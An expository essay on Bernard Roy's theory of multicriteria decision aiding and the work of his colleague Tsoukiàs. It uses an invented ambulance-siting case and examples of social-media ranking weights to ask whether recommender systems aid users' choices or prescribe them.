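# Bernard Roy's theory of decision aiding, and whether AI recommender systems should aid choices or prescribe them

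## Analysts, decision-makers and recommender systems

Decision aiding is the practice of using an explicit model to help someone with a decision while leaving them free to decide. Bernard Roy, a French mathematician and consultant born in 1934, developed a theory of it over several decades, starting from problems business clients brought him in the 1960s. Recommender systems are programs that pick a few items from a very large stock and rank them for a particular user. They choose the posts in a social media feed, the films on a streaming service's home page and the products an online shop promotes. Most learn from records of what people did before. Roy's analysts and the engineers of these systems both say they make recommendations, but they don't always mean the same thing by the word.

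### Operational research and Roy's career

Roy's field was operational research, which Americans call operations research. *What is Operational Research?*, a page from EURO, the association of European operational research societies, describes it as a scientific approach to problems in managing complex systems. In its examples, a bakery used operational research to schedule its delivery lorries and cut their mileage, and hospitals have used it to design appointment systems that shorten the wait without leaving doctors idle. EURO calls the work a team effort among the decision-makers, the analyst and the people who will have to live with the result.

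French practice in the 1960s involved less teamwork. Bouyssou (2002) recounts in *Questionner le passé de la recherche opérationnelle pour préparer son avenir* that the client was supposed to bring all the data and a problem already formulated in the language of operational research. The specialist then withdrew to an office, and the client heard nothing more until the final report.

Roy studied mathematics and statistics in Paris and in October 1957 joined a consulting firm that soon took the name SEMA, according to *Bernard Roy*, a biographical article by two of his former doctoral students (Bouyssou and Vanderpooten, 2019). His best-known early work was in scheduling. In 1958 he had to plan the construction of a large company's new Paris headquarters, a job with several hundred tasks and more than a thousand constraints. He represented each task as a point in a graph and each constraint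 as an arrow between two points, labelled with a minimum delay. If the arrow from task i to task j has delay a(i, j), their start times must satisfy t(j) − t(i) ≥ a(i, j). The longest chain of delays through the graph gives the earliest date at which the whole project can finish. Nobody on the site disputes that finishing earlier is better, so the problem has a right answer that the analyst can find alone.

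Other clients wanted to choose new lines of business, and SEMA had a technique for this called MARSAN. The consultants rated each candidate activity on 48 dimensions, converted the qualitative ratings into numbers more or less arbitrarily, and calculated a weighted sum. Bouyssou and Vanderpooten write that small advantages on several dimensions could make up for a major weakness on another, which nobody wanted, and that the arbitrary conversion strongly influenced the result. Roy responded with the first of the ELECTRE methods, which compare options in pairs instead of adding up a score for each.

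Consulting also made him sceptical of the search for a single best solution. The data were poor, some constraints turned out to be soft, and objectives conflicted. Often several people had a stake in the decision, and it was unclear who, if anyone, was in charge. The model's optimum was therefore not guaranteed to be even acceptable in practice. *Decision-aid*, Roy and Bouyssou's introduction to the field, sets conditions for speaking of an optimum: the options must be mutually exclusive, their set must be fixed and well defined, and their ranking from worst to best must be beyond dispute. The headquarters schedule comes close to meeting these conditions, but the choice of a new line of business fails at least the last.

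After the upheavals of May 1968, Roy taught a doctoral course at the new Université Paris-Dauphine, and in 1971 he took a post there. In 1974 he founded LAMSADE, a research group on modelling for decision aiding, and directed it until 1999. He also kept up his practical work, and from 1980 was scientific adviser to the company that runs public transport in Paris. David and Damart (2011), in *Bernard Roy et l'aide multicritère à la décision*, credit his work with founding the European school of multicriteria decision aiding, which looks for robust and satisfactory choices rather than the optimum sought in classical operational research.

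### A small case: siting an ambulance station

Suppose a town must choose a site for its only ambulance station. The mayor will sign the decision and answer for it, so the mayor is the *decision-maker*, the person for whom or in whose name someone provides decision aid. The town hires an engineer to build a model and explain it to the mayor. The engineer is the *analyst*, though a team can also fill that role.

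Each site under consideration is a *potential action*. Roy and Bouyssou use the term for anything that looks like a possible contribution to the decision, and they say "potential" because the set is likely to change during the study. In their own siting example, the actions may be all the points of a territory, which the analyst describes by coordinates, or a list of plots that meet minimum requirements, such as usable land near a road. Drawing up the list is already part of the decision, since a plot left off it cannot be chosen.

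To compare the sites, the analyst builds *criteria*. A criterion g gives every action a number that reflects its consequences from one point of view, such as speed or noise. If g(b) is at least as large as g(a), that is a reason to say that b is at least as good as a, but only from that point of view.

In this invented example, 70 of every 100 emergency calls come from the town centre, 20 from a northern suburb and 10 from outlying villages. An ambulance at site A, in the centre, takes 3 minutes to reach the centre, 7 to reach the suburb and 14 to reach the villages. From site B, on the ring road, the times are 6, 6 and 8 minutes.

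| Criterion | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 4.9 minutes | 6.2 minutes |
| Calls reached within 8 minutes | 90% | 100% |

Site A is better on average and site B leaves nobody waiting more than eight minutes. The analyst could choose between them by giving each site one point for every per cent of calls reached in time and subtracting w points for every minute of average response. Site A then scores 90 − 4.9w and site B scores 100 − 6.2w, so A wins whenever w is above about 7.7. The result depends on w, which cannot be measured from maps or response times because it expresses how much longer the town will let the villages wait so that the centre can wait less. *Supporting Fair and Efficient Emergency Medical Services in a Large Heterogeneous Region* notes that merging conflicting objectives in ambulance planning into one function requires the decision-maker to settle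 their relative importance beforehand. If the mayor is never told about w, the analyst has made that decision instead.

Constructing even a single criterion involves choices. Roy and Bouyssou compare an action whose wait is always very close to 30 units with another whose wait averages 25 but can be anything from 5 to 60. The average favours the second, but someone who dreads a long wait may reasonably prefer the first, and a criterion based on the average cannot reflect that preference.

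Analysts can still give firm advice. In Slovakia, Jánošíková, Jankovič and colleagues (2021), in *Coverage versus response time objectives in ambulance location*, tested much the same pair of criteria on data from 149,474 ambulance trips and checked the results with a detailed computer simulation. The best layout came from a model that minimised travel time alone. Compared with the existing stations, it cut the average response by 58 seconds and increased the number of high-priority calls reached within eight minutes by 6%. An apparent conflict of values can shrink once the effects of each option are calculated, and here the researchers said outright which criterion planners of such mixed urban and rural systems should use.

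A later study by the same group, *Reorganization of an Emergency Medical System in a Mixed Urban-Rural Area* (Jánošíková, Jankovič and colleagues, 2022), shows the limits of such confidence. The researchers found small towns with two stations where the population seemed to justify one. They could not see why, guessed that there might be a good hospital nearby, and kept one of the two in place out of respect for the earlier decision. They also judged that moving 40% of the stations was a reasonable compromise between benefit and cost. A simulation can estimate the time saved by moving a given share of the stations, but how much disruption each saved minute justifies is for the Slovak government to decide, since it determines by regulation which municipalities get a station.

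### How a recommender system orders a list

A recommender system also has potential actions, millions of them, and something that resembles criteria. Platforms keep many details private, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a common pattern, drawing on company blogs, academic papers by platform staff, journalism and leaked documents.

The system begins by gathering candidates. Automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules, and a quick, rough program cuts the rest to a manageable number, which Thorburn and colleagues put at about 500. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* says that YouTube goes from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code that the social network X, formerly Twitter, released in 2025 and found that the number there is about 1,700 posts.

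Next, models trained on past behaviour predict how likely the user is to like each candidate post, reply to it, share it or respond in other ways. X's default model estimates 15 such probabilities per post.

The system then combines the predictions into a score, usually by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding the results. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosopher's account of how recommenders affect their users, reproduces a simplified formula from Thorburn and colleagues in which the probability of a like has a weight of 1, a comment 3, a share 10 and clickbait minus 10. The system may then adjust the score. With the default settings in X's code, for example, a reply from an account the user does not follow has its score multiplied by 0.5625. Most platforms also vary the order slightly, so that one author does not fill the page, and insert advertisements. The user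 sees the top of the resulting list.

A post's rank depends on how the platform weights each predicted reaction. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report that in 2023 X gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, and that the weights it published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5.0. In an invented example, one post has a 4% chance of a reply, 2% of a repost and 10% of a like, and a second has 1%, 6% and 40%. Under the 2023 weights the first scores 0.61 and the second 0.395, so the first ranks higher. If only the reply weight changes, to 5.0, the scores become 0.27 and 0.31, and the second ranks higher even though the predictions are the same. Li and Gao are right that estimating how a user will react is forecasting, while deciding how much each reaction is worth is a judgment the platform makes. Outsiders cannot always check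 that judgment. In the release that Bekavac and Mayer audited, all 30 ranking weights are set to zero by default and the values actually used are missing.

This has the same form as the town's weighted sum, with its weights w, and as the one Roy gave up on at SEMA. It is also compensatory, since enough predicted likes will make up for a lack of predicted replies. The mayor can ask the analyst where w came from and argue about it, but the user of a feed has no analyst to ask. The engineers who set the weights do part of an analyst's job, but for the platform. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the items that reach the user as those most advantageous to the platform's goals. Thorburn and colleagues give a more generous account, in which the score mixes value to the user with value to the platform, to whoever made the item, and to society.

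### Helping with a choice or handing over an answer

Some researchers hold a view of recommenders similar to Roy's view of decision aiding. In *Human Decision Making and Recommender Systems*, Jameson, Willemsen and colleagues (2015) define recommenders as tools for helping people make better choices. They consider small and medium-sized choices, such as what to buy or read, and expressly exclude large ones such as where to build a new airport, the kind of problem decision aiding was developed to address. They describe two ways to keep the chooser involved. The system can do part of the work, for instance by narrowing thousands of options to a handful and letting the person choose among them. Or it can recommend one option and explain its reasoning, so that the person can follow the advice, use some of the reasoning or reject both. On this view, rejecting the recommendation is not a failure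 if the person ends up satisfied with their choice.

Jameson and colleagues call this an idealization and acknowledge exceptions. A designer who wants to steer people toward healthier food or a particular company's products has a motive to bias the system's advice. People also sometimes prefer not to be consulted, as when a program picks and plays the next song to save them the chore of choosing. Jameson and colleagues would often call such a system an "agent" instead of a "recommender".

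Most research on recommenders takes a different approach. Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024) write in *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* that the usual paper proposes a new algorithm for films or online shopping and measures how accurately it predicts recorded behaviour, with no people taking part in the test. An algorithm can score very well on that measure without helping anyone choose better.

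The terms "recommending" and "prescriptive" do not help to distinguish aiding a choice from prescribing one. Roy (2005), in *Paradigms and Challenges*, took "recommending" to imply that the decision-maker remains completely free afterwards. A platform's "recommended for you" does not imply this, even if the user is free to scroll on. INFORMS, the American operations research society, uses "prescriptive analytics" in *Operations Research & Analytics* for methods that provide actionable advice, which a client may presumably ignore, although "prescriptive" sounds firmer than "recommended".

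Should a recommender system help its users form a choice, or give them an answer? The question is harder to settle because the two can look the same. The mayor might open a laptop and see site B ranked above site A. That ranking could come from an afternoon with the engineer, in which the mayor saw how long the villages would wait under each plan and chose w accordingly, or from a program that estimated w from the sites other towns had picked. To tell the two apart, one would have to know how the ranking was produced and whether the mayor can still ask why B is first, try another w, or add a third site. Even after an afternoon with the engineer, a mayor with a council meeting in five minutes may take the first site on the list, treating the aid as an answer.

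## What Roy meant by aiding a decision

A mayor who spends an afternoon with an engineer may choose the same ambulance site as a mayor who only glances at a ranked list. From the 1970s onward, Roy tried several times to define what working with the engineer adds. His 2005 definition, in *Paradigms and Challenges*, is two long sentences, and nearly every phrase excludes something from decision aiding.

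### The definition, phrase by phrase

Roy defines decision aiding as "the activity of the person who" gives the help, so it is something one person does for another. In *A conceptual framework for a normative theory of "decision-aid"*, Roy (1976) had assigned the activity to a scientist. By 2005 he allowed anyone to do it, provided they used "explicit but not necessarily completely formalized models". The mayor can examine and dispute an explicit model. It doesn't need equations, so a table comparing two sites on two criteria is enough. A friend's hunch that site A feels right doesn't qualify, even if the friend's hunches are usually good.

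Tsoukiàs (2003), Roy's colleague at LAMSADE, draws a similar boundary in *On the concept of decision aiding process*. Tsoukiàs reserves the term "decision aiding" for help given in a formal language, which reduces the ambiguity of ordinary language. Lawyers and psychotherapists also help people decide, but they take advantage of that ambiguity. At the time, Tsoukiàs knew of nobody who had proposed formal methods for weddings, divorces, drug addiction or leisure, and leisure is now one of the main things recommender systems deal with.

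The analyst helps someone obtain "elements of responses" to the questions that a stakeholder in the decision has raised. The stakeholder then puts the answer together from these elements. The stakeholder need not be the person who signs; the outlying villages, for example, could hire their own engineer. Roy lists five things an analyst can reasonably contribute: an account of who is involved, what they could do and what would follow; some order in how the decision unfolds; a framework in which people who disagree can understand each other; a recommendation; and help in making the final decision legitimate. He adds that the elements "usually", but not always, lead toward recommending or favouring a course of action, so an analyst who only clarifies the question has still given aid.

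The definition ends with a standard of success. The recommended behaviour should increase "the consistency between the evolution of the process and this stakeholder's objectives" and values. Roy speaks of a process because, as he had written in 1976, a decision very rarely reflects the preferences of one person or one well-identified group. Consistency with what the stakeholder wants is a more modest goal than finding the best decision. Taken literally, it would allow an engineer to aid a mayor who wants to put the station next to a cousin's garage. *Is there an Ethical Operational Research?* (2022) fills part of this gap by arguing that analysts who work for a client can and should keep an independent view of the client's problem, and should be able to point out aspects the client does not see. That gives the engineer grounds to object, but they come from professional ethics rather than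 from Roy's definition.

### Recommending and prescribing

When Roy speaks of "recommending", the analyst and the decision-maker both know that the decision-maker remains free. By 2005 the word was increasingly replacing "prescription", which Roy thought was in many cases the wrong name for what a team of analysts might achieve. His experience helps explain this objection, since in 1976 he had remarked on how hard it is for a scientist to convince the main people involved to adopt a model's optimal solution. If they will treat the result as a suggestion anyway, it is inaccurate to call it a prescription.

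Roy also had a technical reason for modesty. He thought that running one procedure on one set of data rarely gives enough support for a recommendation, let alone a prescription. The analyst should repeat the calculation with other, equally realistic data and assumptions, and base the recommendation on the conclusions that still hold.

In the ambulance example, site A beats site B only when w, the number of points a site loses per minute of average response time, is above about 7.7. If the mayor is sure that w lies between 3 and 6, B is the better site on these figures. But suppose the rush hour adds a minute to every trip from B into the town centre. B's average then rises from 6.2 to 6.9 minutes, B still reaches every call within eight minutes, and A wins whenever w is above 5. The engineer can now recommend B firmly only if w is below 5, because between 5 and 6 the answer depends on the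 traffic. Roy would have the engineer submit this conditional answer, with the assumptions behind it, to the mayor's judgment.

### Four limits on objectivity

Roy warned that people who claim to shed objective light on a decision are often defending a position they already hold. He set such cases aside and found four limits that apply even to an analyst who sincerely wants to be objective.

The border between feasible and infeasible options is often fuzzy, and the study itself can move it. A factory's maximum output depends on whether the owner is willing to pay for overtime or subcontractors. A plot too small for the planned ambulance station may become large enough once somebody asks whether the station needs a second garage.

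Another limit is that a decision-maker's preferences are partly unclear. Between firm convictions, Roy wrote, lie "hazy zones of uncertainty, half held belief, or indeed conflicts and contradictions". Preferences are even less clear when the decision-maker is a "mythical person", as when an analyst works in the name of "the town". By asking questions, the analyst resolves some of these conflicts and casts doubt on some of the convictions, with effects that nobody can fully predict or even notice.

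The data are a third source of trouble, because they are often imprecise and some of them reflect one person's values. In *Ne Pas Confondre* (Do Not Confuse), Roy (2015) developed this point with a distinction from the writer Paul Watzlawick. The area of a plot, the length of a metro journey and the decibel level of a siren are first-order realities, which repeated measurement can check. The nuisance the siren causes, the value of time and the beauty of a landscape are second-order realities, on which people can agree only by accepting a working hypothesis. A figure for nuisance can be suitable or unsuitable, but Roy thought it a mistake to call it inexact, as a decibel figure can be, because nuisance has no exact value.

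A mathematical model alone can rarely show that a decision is good or bad, because the quality of a decision also depends on how people reach it and carry it out. Roy learned this even in scheduling, the field of his early successes. In the 1960s and 1970s he saw that optimal schedules were often unusable, because the formal problem fitted the real one poorly and could not keep up with changing circumstances.

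Roy concluded from these limits that nobody can prove scientifically that a given decision is the best. He did not conclude that all answers are equally good, since the engineer can still get a driving time wrong. He asked analysts to acknowledge the role of subjectivity in the study so that others could examine it.

### Two conceptions of aiding

Roy drew these ideas together in a 2009 speech, published as *Two conceptions of decision aiding* (Roy, 2010), which contrasts a mainly positivist conception with a mainly constructivist one. On the positivist conception, the analyst looks for the best decision. This assumes that an optimum exists and that the decision-maker's preferences exist before the study begins, so that the analyst can measure them. On the constructivist conception, the analyst and the decision-maker build a model together and don't need either assumption.

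He had long explained the difference with a parlour game, which he retells in *Ne Pas Confondre*. One player asks yes-or-no questions to discover a story the others claim to have made up. There is no story, and the others have agreed to say yes if a question ends in a vowel and no if it ends in a consonant, unless that would contradict an earlier answer. Suppose the player asks "Did it happen at sea?" and is told yes, then "Was there a storm?" and is told no, then "Did the captain fall in love?" and is told yes. The player now believes the story is about a captain who fell in love on a calm sea, and has no reason to suspect that the questions created it.

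An analyst can make the same mistake. Many published methods use questions to uncover a person's utility function, a formula that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the person values it. Their designers suppose that this function already guides the person's decisions. In Roy's view, people's actual preferences are much less developed than that and may not fit the formula, but the questions produce a function anyway, just as the game produces a story.

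The game exaggerates. Its players answer by a rule unrelated to any story, whereas a mayor asked about ambulances does care about some things more than others. The game shows that consistent answers don't prove the preferences existed before the questions, but it can't show how often they didn't.

#### What a criterion weight is

Roy illustrates the two conceptions with the weight of a criterion. On the positivist view, the mayor's w has a true value, which a careful engineer can estimate with more or less error. On the constructivist view, w has no true value, so the mayor and the engineer settle on a figure that seems plausible and see what follows from it. They may also set lower and upper limits, but in *Ne Pas Confondre* Roy insists that these limits mark the range of values that suit the purpose, not a margin of error around a true value.

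A weight also has no meaning until someone chooses the rule that uses it. Tsoukiàs explains that in a weighted sum the weights are rates of exchange between criteria, while in a majority procedure they measure each criterion's voting power. Suppose the mayor says that reaching calls within eight minutes is "twice as important" as average speed. In a majority procedure, reaching calls in time has two votes out of three, so site B wins, and it would still win even if its average were twenty minutes worse. In a weighted sum, "twice as important" might mean that w is 0.5, and B wins by 96.9 to 87.55. But if the engineer had measured time in seconds, the same 0.5 would amount to 30 points a minute, and A would win by −57 to −86.

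A positivist could fairly reply that the engineer asked a bad question, and that a better one might find a stable preference, such as how many extra seconds of average response the mayor would accept so that one more call in a hundred gets a response in time. If the mayor gives about the same figure next week, and again when the engineer rewords the question, it is reasonable to say that the preference was already there. But sometimes there is no stable preference to find. In *From decision theory to decision aiding methodology*, Tsoukiàs recalls psychological experiments in which people gave totally different answers depending on whether the experimenter described the options as gains or losses. Which conception fits may therefore vary from question to question, even for the same mayor.

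Roy says that the two conceptions are compatible and do not cover every way of working. In *Decision science or decision-aid science?* (1993), he had distinguished three paths: realism, in which analysts seek descriptions to discover; the axiomatic path, in which they seek norms to prescribe; and constructivism, in which they seek working hypotheses to recommend. By 2005 he wanted to use realism only to describe a decision's surroundings, such as its physical or financial setting. For the aid itself, he favoured combining constructivism with the axiomatic path, with some precautions. Greco, a researcher in the same field, quotes Roy's image of constructivist models as keys, which may or may not open locks that may or may not be worth opening.

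The distinction matters most when a model was built without the person it serves. In *Ne Pas Confondre* Roy considers analysts who build the model that best reproduces a database of past decisions, much like the program that estimated w from the sites other towns had picked. He allows that the method is realistic and objective, but says that this alone does not justify using the model for future decisions. However closely the model fits the data, someone must first ask whether the past decisions were good. The analyst must also check that the people who made them were not relying on information missing from the database, and that the model captures their reasoning and is not a meaningless artefact.

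### The four products of an aiding process

If the preferences and even the problem take shape during the study, an analyst needs a way to track what has been settled. Tsoukiàs proposes treating the study as if it had to deliver four products under a contract. He calls the person who asks for help a "client" because that person may have no power to decide.

The *problem situation* describes who has the problem, why it is a problem, who decides and who will bear the consequences. Formally, it consists of the participants, what each has at stake and what resources each commits. Drawing it up can reveal that a client wants the study only to justify a choice, or because they have to report to a superior. The engineer would like to know this before measuring any driving times.

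The *problem formulation* turns the client's concern into a formal question. It specifies the potential actions, the points of view from which to judge them, and what to do with them, such as choosing one or ranking them. Tsoukiàs writes that "half of a problem is deciding what to decide," and gives the example of a client who needs new buses. The question could be which supplier, which offer, or which combination of offers to choose. Asking about suppliers encourages the client to think about a long-term relationship. Asking for a single offer implicitly assumes that all the buses will come from one company. He also mentions a couple who began by comparing one-week holiday packages in their own country and ended up considering a month in the Pacific.

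The *evaluation model* is the part most textbooks cover. It contains the options, the measurements and their scales, the criteria, some treatment of uncertainty and a rule for combining everything. The table of ambulance sites and the formula containing w together form an example.

The *final recommendation* translates the model's result back into the client's language. Tsoukiàs wants three checks first: how much the result changes when the parameters change slightly, how well the proposed solution would do in bad circumstances, and whether the people around the client will regard the recommendation as legitimate. Without that legitimacy, he writes, it won't be implemented. He also wants the client to understand the result well enough to feel ownership of it.

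A study may skip some of these products, because a client who finally understands the question may need no evaluation model. The products can also change as time passes, as in Tsoukiàs's story of a person deciding how to spend an evening. The person would most like to see a friend, but one friend is busy, another dislikes cinemas and discos, and the plans possible with the third do not appeal. Going out alone is the next best idea, but by now it is too late to find a restaurant or a concert, so the person goes to the bar across the street. The criterion had changed from pleasure to time, so a program that kept ranking the options by pleasure would have been addressing an outdated question.

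In these terms, a learned recommender has an evaluation model and uses it to produce a ranking. The platform deals with the problem situation and problem formulation before any particular user arrives.

### Normative, descriptive, prescriptive and constructive

Tsoukiàs also sorts approaches to decision aiding by where the analyst gets the "model of rationality", the account of what choosing well means.

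| Approach | How the analyst obtains the model | Tsoukiàs's analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | Postulates it in advance, for everyone | Laws and religious norms |
| Descriptive | Observes how people make similar decisions | A scientist deriving laws from observations |
| Prescriptive | Uncovers it from this client's answers | A physician questioning a patient |
| Constructive | Builds it with the client until both agree | A designer developing a product with the client |

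In *From decision theory to decision aiding methodology*, Tsoukiàs applies all four approaches to a client with a health problem, several possible diagnoses and several treatments. A normative analyst assigns probabilities to the diagnoses and values to the outcomes, then finds the treatment with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the client's preferences violate the axioms behind this calculation, the client has to revise those preferences. A descriptive analyst looks at how other people in similar circumstances decided. A prescriptive analyst looks for a rule that fits this client's own answers, even if they are incomplete or run in a circle, so that treatment x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. These three analysts all assume that the client needs a treatment. A constructive analyst questions even that, since the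 best thing might be a long vacation. Tsoukiàs notes that psychotherapists of the 1960s had followed a similar principle, treating the definition of a problem and its solution as one process.

A "prescriptive" analyst in this sense adapts to the client, who remains free to refuse the advice, although the comparison with a physician does not make this obvious. Other authors use the word differently. Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2018), in *On the rationality of Decision Aiding processes*, report that Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, three influential decision theorists, applied it to methodologists and consultants who try to improve decisions in practice. LAMSADE's *CNRS 2000*, a French statement of research, describes work on decision aiding in Roy's own sense as "prescriptive". Roy himself linked prescribing with the axiomatic path, which is closer to what Tsoukiàs calls normative. The word "normative"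 can also mislead, since Roy put it in the title of his 1976 paper and then explained that the norms apply to the scientist's work and not to the decision-maker.

Tsoukiàs later criticised the scheme himself. He and Meinard point out that a process which ends in advice can never be purely descriptive, and that authors had applied the older categories to mathematical tools, ways of working and whole disciplines without saying which they meant. They replaced the scheme with one based on which assumptions the analyst is willing to question. The approach still depends, as in the earlier work, on how the analyst proceeds and not on the mathematics. A constructive study can end with an ordinary optimisation algorithm, and an analyst who imposes a favourite method on the client is not working constructively, however flexible the method. So using a weighted sum to rank posts does not by itself make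 a platform's ranking a prescription. How the platform arrived at the weights, and whether the user had any part in that, matters more.

### One option and a tired board

For Tsoukiàs, decision aiding needs two parties. A person who applies a decision tool alone is making a decision, and any analyst present acts as a tutor or a "clone" of the decision-maker. Aiding starts when a client, who knows the subject, and an analyst, who knows the methods, have to agree on an account of the client's concerns. Tsoukiàs treats making and aiding decisions as two situations, and notes that Roy had treated them as two approaches.

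On this view, a mayor with a spreadsheet is just deciding. Someone who picks a film from a streaming service's home page seems to be doing the same, except that the mayor typed w into the spreadsheet, while the streaming service chose the weights behind its home page, partly for its own reasons. The viewer is alone with a tool that reflects another party's judgments, so neither of Tsoukiàs's situations describes this case very well.

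The presence of two parties does not guarantee aid either. A company's board might spend six hours on other business before a consultant shows it one slide, which recommends Lyon for a new warehouse. The consultant sincerely adds that the directors are free to decide otherwise, and they approve Lyon in four minutes. In practice the consultant has chosen the site, even though the case seems to meet every part of Roy's definition: a person giving help, an explicit model, a question the board had asked, a recommendation and the freedom to refuse it.

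Three options would not necessarily have been better than one, since the consultant could have picked two weak alternatives to Lyon. A single option is sometimes all a board needs. If the directors had chosen the criteria in the spring, seen why four other cities dropped out and then asked for one name, the slide would only have completed their own work. The number of options matters less than whether the directors know what would have to change for Lyon to lose, and whether they still have the time and standing to ask for that change.

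Roy came close to this test ten years after the 2005 definition. In *Ne Pas Confondre*, he argues that the legitimacy of constructive aid depends on whether the stakeholders or decision-makers understand the analyst's procedure, and on whether the analyst has made the hypotheses and results intelligible to them. Neither condition is met in the case of the tired board. The 2005 definition includes neither condition. It relies on both sides being aware of the decision-maker's freedom, but people can be aware of a freedom that they are too tired or too hurried to use. Rest would not fully solve the problem. *Is there an Ethical Operational Research?* warns that even clients who have agreed to an analyst's modelling choices are unlikely to realise how much changing any of them could alter the outcome.

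Roy also accepted procedures that decide some cases without anyone reviewing them. His 1976 paper describes a procedure for credit requests or school applications that accepts the sufficiently good ones and rejects those that are far too bad "without the intervention of the decision-maker", who sees only the doubtful ones. A bank manager who has agreed to such a procedure is still free to change it, so it may well be an aid to the manager, but the applicants it rejects have simply received a decision.

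### Forming preferences and steering them

If decision aiding helps to form preferences, analysts need some way to distinguish it from manipulation. Roy acknowledged this influence openly. In 1976 he gave modelling a passive role, in which it reflects preferences that people already have, and an active role, in which the model "contributes to the formation and evolution of the preferences" of the people involved. It can lead them to accept possibilities they had previously rejected, which could also describe a car salesman's work. The influence can also be very slight. In Tsoukiàs's example, an analyst who asks a client "where to go this night?" has already excluded staying at home.

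Roy's first defence is that every analyst has this influence, including those who believe they are only measuring. He wrote in 2015 that someone who admits to helping construct the results can no longer pose as an outsider to the decision. This is a good reason for candour, but it doesn't show that the influence is harmless.

A better defence looks at how the analyst uses the influence. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (Meinard and Tsoukiàs, 2022) sets two conditions. The analyst's justification must actually convince the people it addresses, and the analyst must have organised it around an active search for as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. A good car salesman regularly meets the first condition, but to meet the second he would have to look for reasons why the customer should not buy the car. In the boardroom, the consultant would have had to seek out the best case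 against Lyon and put it to the directors. The second condition is demanding, and somebody has to judge when the search has gone far enough. If the analyst makes that judgement, the client must again rely on the analyst's honesty.

The client's satisfaction is a much weaker safeguard. Tsoukiàs wants clients to feel that they own the result, and *Is there an Ethical Operational Research?* repeats the requirement, but skilful steering produces the same feeling. Roy's standard of consistency has a related gap, because it does not specify whether a choice should fit the client's values from the start of the study or the end. Suppose the mayor cares mostly about the villages at first, but the engineer's questions shift that concern to the centre, and the mayor picks site A. The choice fits only the mayor's later values. It would be wrong to insist on the earlier ones, since the mayor may have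 learned something, but the later ones cannot settle the matter because the engineer might have manipulated them. A third point of comparison is a person's deliberated judgment, the view they would hold after considering the relevant arguments and counter-arguments, though this is harder to observe than either set of values.

Aiding and steering can have the same effect on a person, so an observer who sees only the final choice cannot tell which took place. They must differ in procedure, that is, in whether the analyst disclosed the assumptions, looked for objections and worked toward the client's objectives instead of someone else's.

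### How different is English-speaking decision analysis?

Roy's positivist conception only partly resembles decision analysis as practised in Britain and America. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, credits Howard with introducing the term "decision analysis" in 1966, for "a logical procedure for the balancing of the factors that influence a decision". It presents Roy's decision aiding as a slightly different perspective. Howard, too, wanted an explicit model that included uncertainties, values and preferences, but Roy puts more stress on the model's purpose. The survey quotes his view that models and results are tools for "developing convictions and allowing them to evolve", and for communicating about the basis of those convictions.

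The idea that preferences are constructed also developed outside France. *I Want It That Way* (2023) traces how researchers came to see preferences more as something people build than something they discover. Some of these researchers worked within multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision analysis that represents a person's preferences over several criteria with a single function. In Britain in the 1970s, analysts developed methods such as Soft Systems Methodology and cognitive mapping, which focus on helping a group agree on what its problem is. According to Tsoukiàs, their advocates thought that once people understood a problem, solving it was secondary and usually simple. On this point they were more constructivist than Roy, who still wanted an evaluation model in most cases.

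Researchers who cite Roy do not always write as constructivists. Just before quoting his definition in full, *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) says the analyst's task is to "reflect the preferences of the DM [decision-maker] as faithfully as possible", which assumes that those preferences already exist.

Roy conceded part of the point when he wrote that his two conceptions are compatible and are not the only ones. He also allowed that a constructive study may end in a well-posed problem of the classical kind. The two traditions are also closer mathematically than they appear. Tsoukiàs reports that Bouyssou and Pirlot found a common set of axioms for methods that calculate a single score and methods that compare options in pairs. Roy's distinction is therefore overdrawn as a contrast between two national schools. It works better as a contrast between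 two ways of conducting a study, which an analyst in either country might adopt.

Some disagreement remains over how to respond when the decision-maker hesitates. Suppose the mayor says on Monday that the villages must come first and on Tuesday that the centre must. A normative analyst, as Tsoukiàs describes the type, treats the contradiction as an error for the mayor to correct. Tsoukiàs himself would treat it as information about how to continue the study. Roy would go further and class the two sites as incomparable in the model for the time being, meaning that the available information doesn't justify ranking one above the other or treating them as equal. In *Ne Pas Confondre* he complains that the founders of decision theory knew of such cases and, without much justification, counted them as ties.

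## Choosing, sorting, ranking, describing, and options that cannot be compared

If the engineer in the ambulance study accepts that two sites are incomparable for now, a complete ranking is impossible. The engineer can still narrow a list of twenty sites to those two, or describe how each would affect the villages. Roy wanted analysts to decide early in a study which form their help would take. He called each form a *problematic*, meaning a way of posing the question.

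### Four forms of help

Roy (1980), in *L’aide à la décision*, defined four problematics: choosing, sorting, ranking and describing.

*Choosing* means selecting as few options as the evidence can justify, so that the decision-maker can then pick one. In one of Roy's examples, a school is looking for a site. An earlier phase of the study rejected 12 sites and kept five, and the analyst now hopes to identify the best. The analyst will name a single site only if the reasons are likely to convince the director and withstand attack from the other people involved. Otherwise, the analyst will present two or three sites and describe what is distinctive about each. Roy thought these sites were more likely to be incomparable than equal.

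*Sorting* assigns each option to a predefined category on the option's own merits. Roy compared it to an ordinary examination, which a candidate passes or fails regardless of how the others do. *Ranking* arranges options in classes from best to worst, with equally good options in the same class. It is like a competitive examination, where only relative position counts. The order need not be complete, and Roy thought a partial order could mean more than a complete one when data are imprecise and criteria conflict.

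*Describing* only sets out the options and their consequences. Roy observed that clients often want nothing more, and that this kind of help formulates a problem more than it solves one. When no option meets every requirement, the analyst can only describe, going through the requirements one at a time to see which could be relaxed and what that would make possible.

A website for renting flats could offer any of the four.

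| Form of help | What the person receives | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | As few options as the evidence justifies | A shortlist of two flats, neither of them first |
| Sorting | A category for each option | "Suits you", "worth a visit" or "unsuitable" beside each flat |
| Ranking | An order of preference, possibly with ties and gaps | A list with the best match at the top |
| Describing | The options and their consequences | A table of rents, journey times and floor areas |

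The wording on the screen can be misleading. If the site puts "suits you" beside the ten highest-scoring flats, it is still ranking, because it would label ten flats even in a week when none of them suited the user. If it were sorting, it could leave the category empty. A social media feed likewise always has a first post, even when none of the posts would interest the user much.

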